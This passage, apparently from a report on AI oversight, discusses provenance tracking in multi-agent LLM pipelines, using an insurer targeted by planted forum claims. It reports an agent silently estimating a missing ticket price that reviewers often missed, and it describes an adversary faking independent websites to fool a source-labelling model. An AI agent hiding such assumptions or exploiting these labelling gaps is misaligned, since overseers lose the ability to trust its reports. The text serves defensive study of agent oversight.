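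**The pipeline can keep trusted and untrusted material apart.** One agent could summarise official notices and another the forums, with their summaries in separate sections of the report. This would prevent sentences that mix a true notice with a planted post, and would concentrate the planted claims where the analyst can look for them. Suppose that over 25 days the four original agents supply 250 items each, and all 50 planted claims come through the forum agent. Planted claims then make up 5% of the whole feed but 20% of the forum section. If the analyst has a d′ of 1 and a neutral criterion, she catches about 35 planted claims whether she judges the whole feed or only the forum section, but she wrongly flags 293 genuine items in the whole feed and 62 in the forum section.

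The same separation can apply to what agents do. Wang and colleagues describe defences that track untrusted data through a system and stop it from influencing sensitive actions. For instance, the insurer could prevent the report agent from recommending a new route based only on forum posts. But then a true forum post about a sudden strike would have to wait for confirmation. And, as with forged marks, a planted claim that got into the official section would escape scrutiny.

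**The report should show when sources share an origin.** If three pages repeat one post, it should count them as one source. Showing how the pages are connected may not be enough. When Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a map of the citations, it still called 22 of 30 weakly sourced claims established, but it accepted none when told that the sourcing was weak. People can make a similar mistake, known as the illusion of consensus, even when they know that several reports share one source. A statement such as "three pages, one independent source" might work better than a diagram, although nobody seems to have compared the two with human readers.

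The software must first work out which page copied which. Jiao and colleagues supplied the citations, but real pages often don't cite their sources. Publication dates and similar wording offer clues, but an adversary can disguise both by rewording each copy and posting from several accounts.

**Software could help withdraw claims that depend on a discredited source.** When the insurer learns that the post was false, the software could follow the post's links forward to the summary, the review, the advice, and any forecast that assumed the closure. It could withdraw statements that relied only on the post and recalculate those that had other support. It could also give the analyst a list of problems that only a person can fix, such as ships already on a longer route. Everyone who had read the claim would also need a correction.

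It is hard to choose which links to follow. If the report agent read all the week's items before writing, every sentence has a recorded link to the planted post, and following every link would mean withdrawing the entire report. If the software follows only explicit citations, it will miss advice that was influenced by the closure but doesn't mention it. Wang and colleagues list recovery as one purpose of tracing, but they describe better tests of it as an open challenge.

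### Clutter, cost and misplaced confidence

More provenance information gives people more to read, and they already struggle with the records that agents produce. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first, people used the agent's normal log of its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find one, and only half of the people affected noticed.

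The second study tested shorter displays. People identified 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they saw a summary with links to the evidence, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The analyst might likewise be reassured to see that a claim had gone through retrieval, summary and review. She might be more likely to check the claim if the display listed "the forum post is accurate" as an assumption.

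Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display based on what they had learned. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made errors with no visible sign of failure. When people missed these errors, they were often highly confident, and some saw evidence of a fault but misinterpreted it.

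People may not read a long record at all. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports interviews with 17 software developers, who said they oversee agents mostly through spot checks and rules of thumb. A full history of every claim is therefore more useful if the analyst can open it when she has a doubt than if she has to read it each morning.

More detailed records cost the insurer more, and Wang and colleagues note that tracing individual words is the most detailed and most expensive option. Investigating a failure can also be expensive. On LongRCA, having DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash examine a log one step at a time used about 950,000 tokens per failure and found the exact step in 8% of cases. Luo and colleagues' method used about 22,000 tokens and found it in 22%. Computing may cost much less than the analyst's time, since experts needed 27 minutes per failure for Who&When. The insurer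 could save money by keeping detailed records only for claims that lead to advice, but it would have to predict which claims will.

The most serious objection is that a wrong record can make a pipeline more dangerous. When Jiao and colleagues had a weak model label the sources, it wrongly marked 41 of the 100 weak cases as independently supported. Four other models then gave 164 answers based on these wrong labels. They called the claim established in 159 of them, passing on bad judgements as reliably as they had passed on good ones.

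An adversary would therefore have good reason to attack the step that assigns the labels. It could set up two websites that appear independent, so that the closure claim gets the label "two independent sources" and passes every later check. The analyst would then see a planted claim that looks better sourced than many true ones. The insurer can measure this risk by regularly giving the labelling model claims whose origins the insurer knows, including some backed by copies disguised as independent sources, and counting how many labels are wrong.
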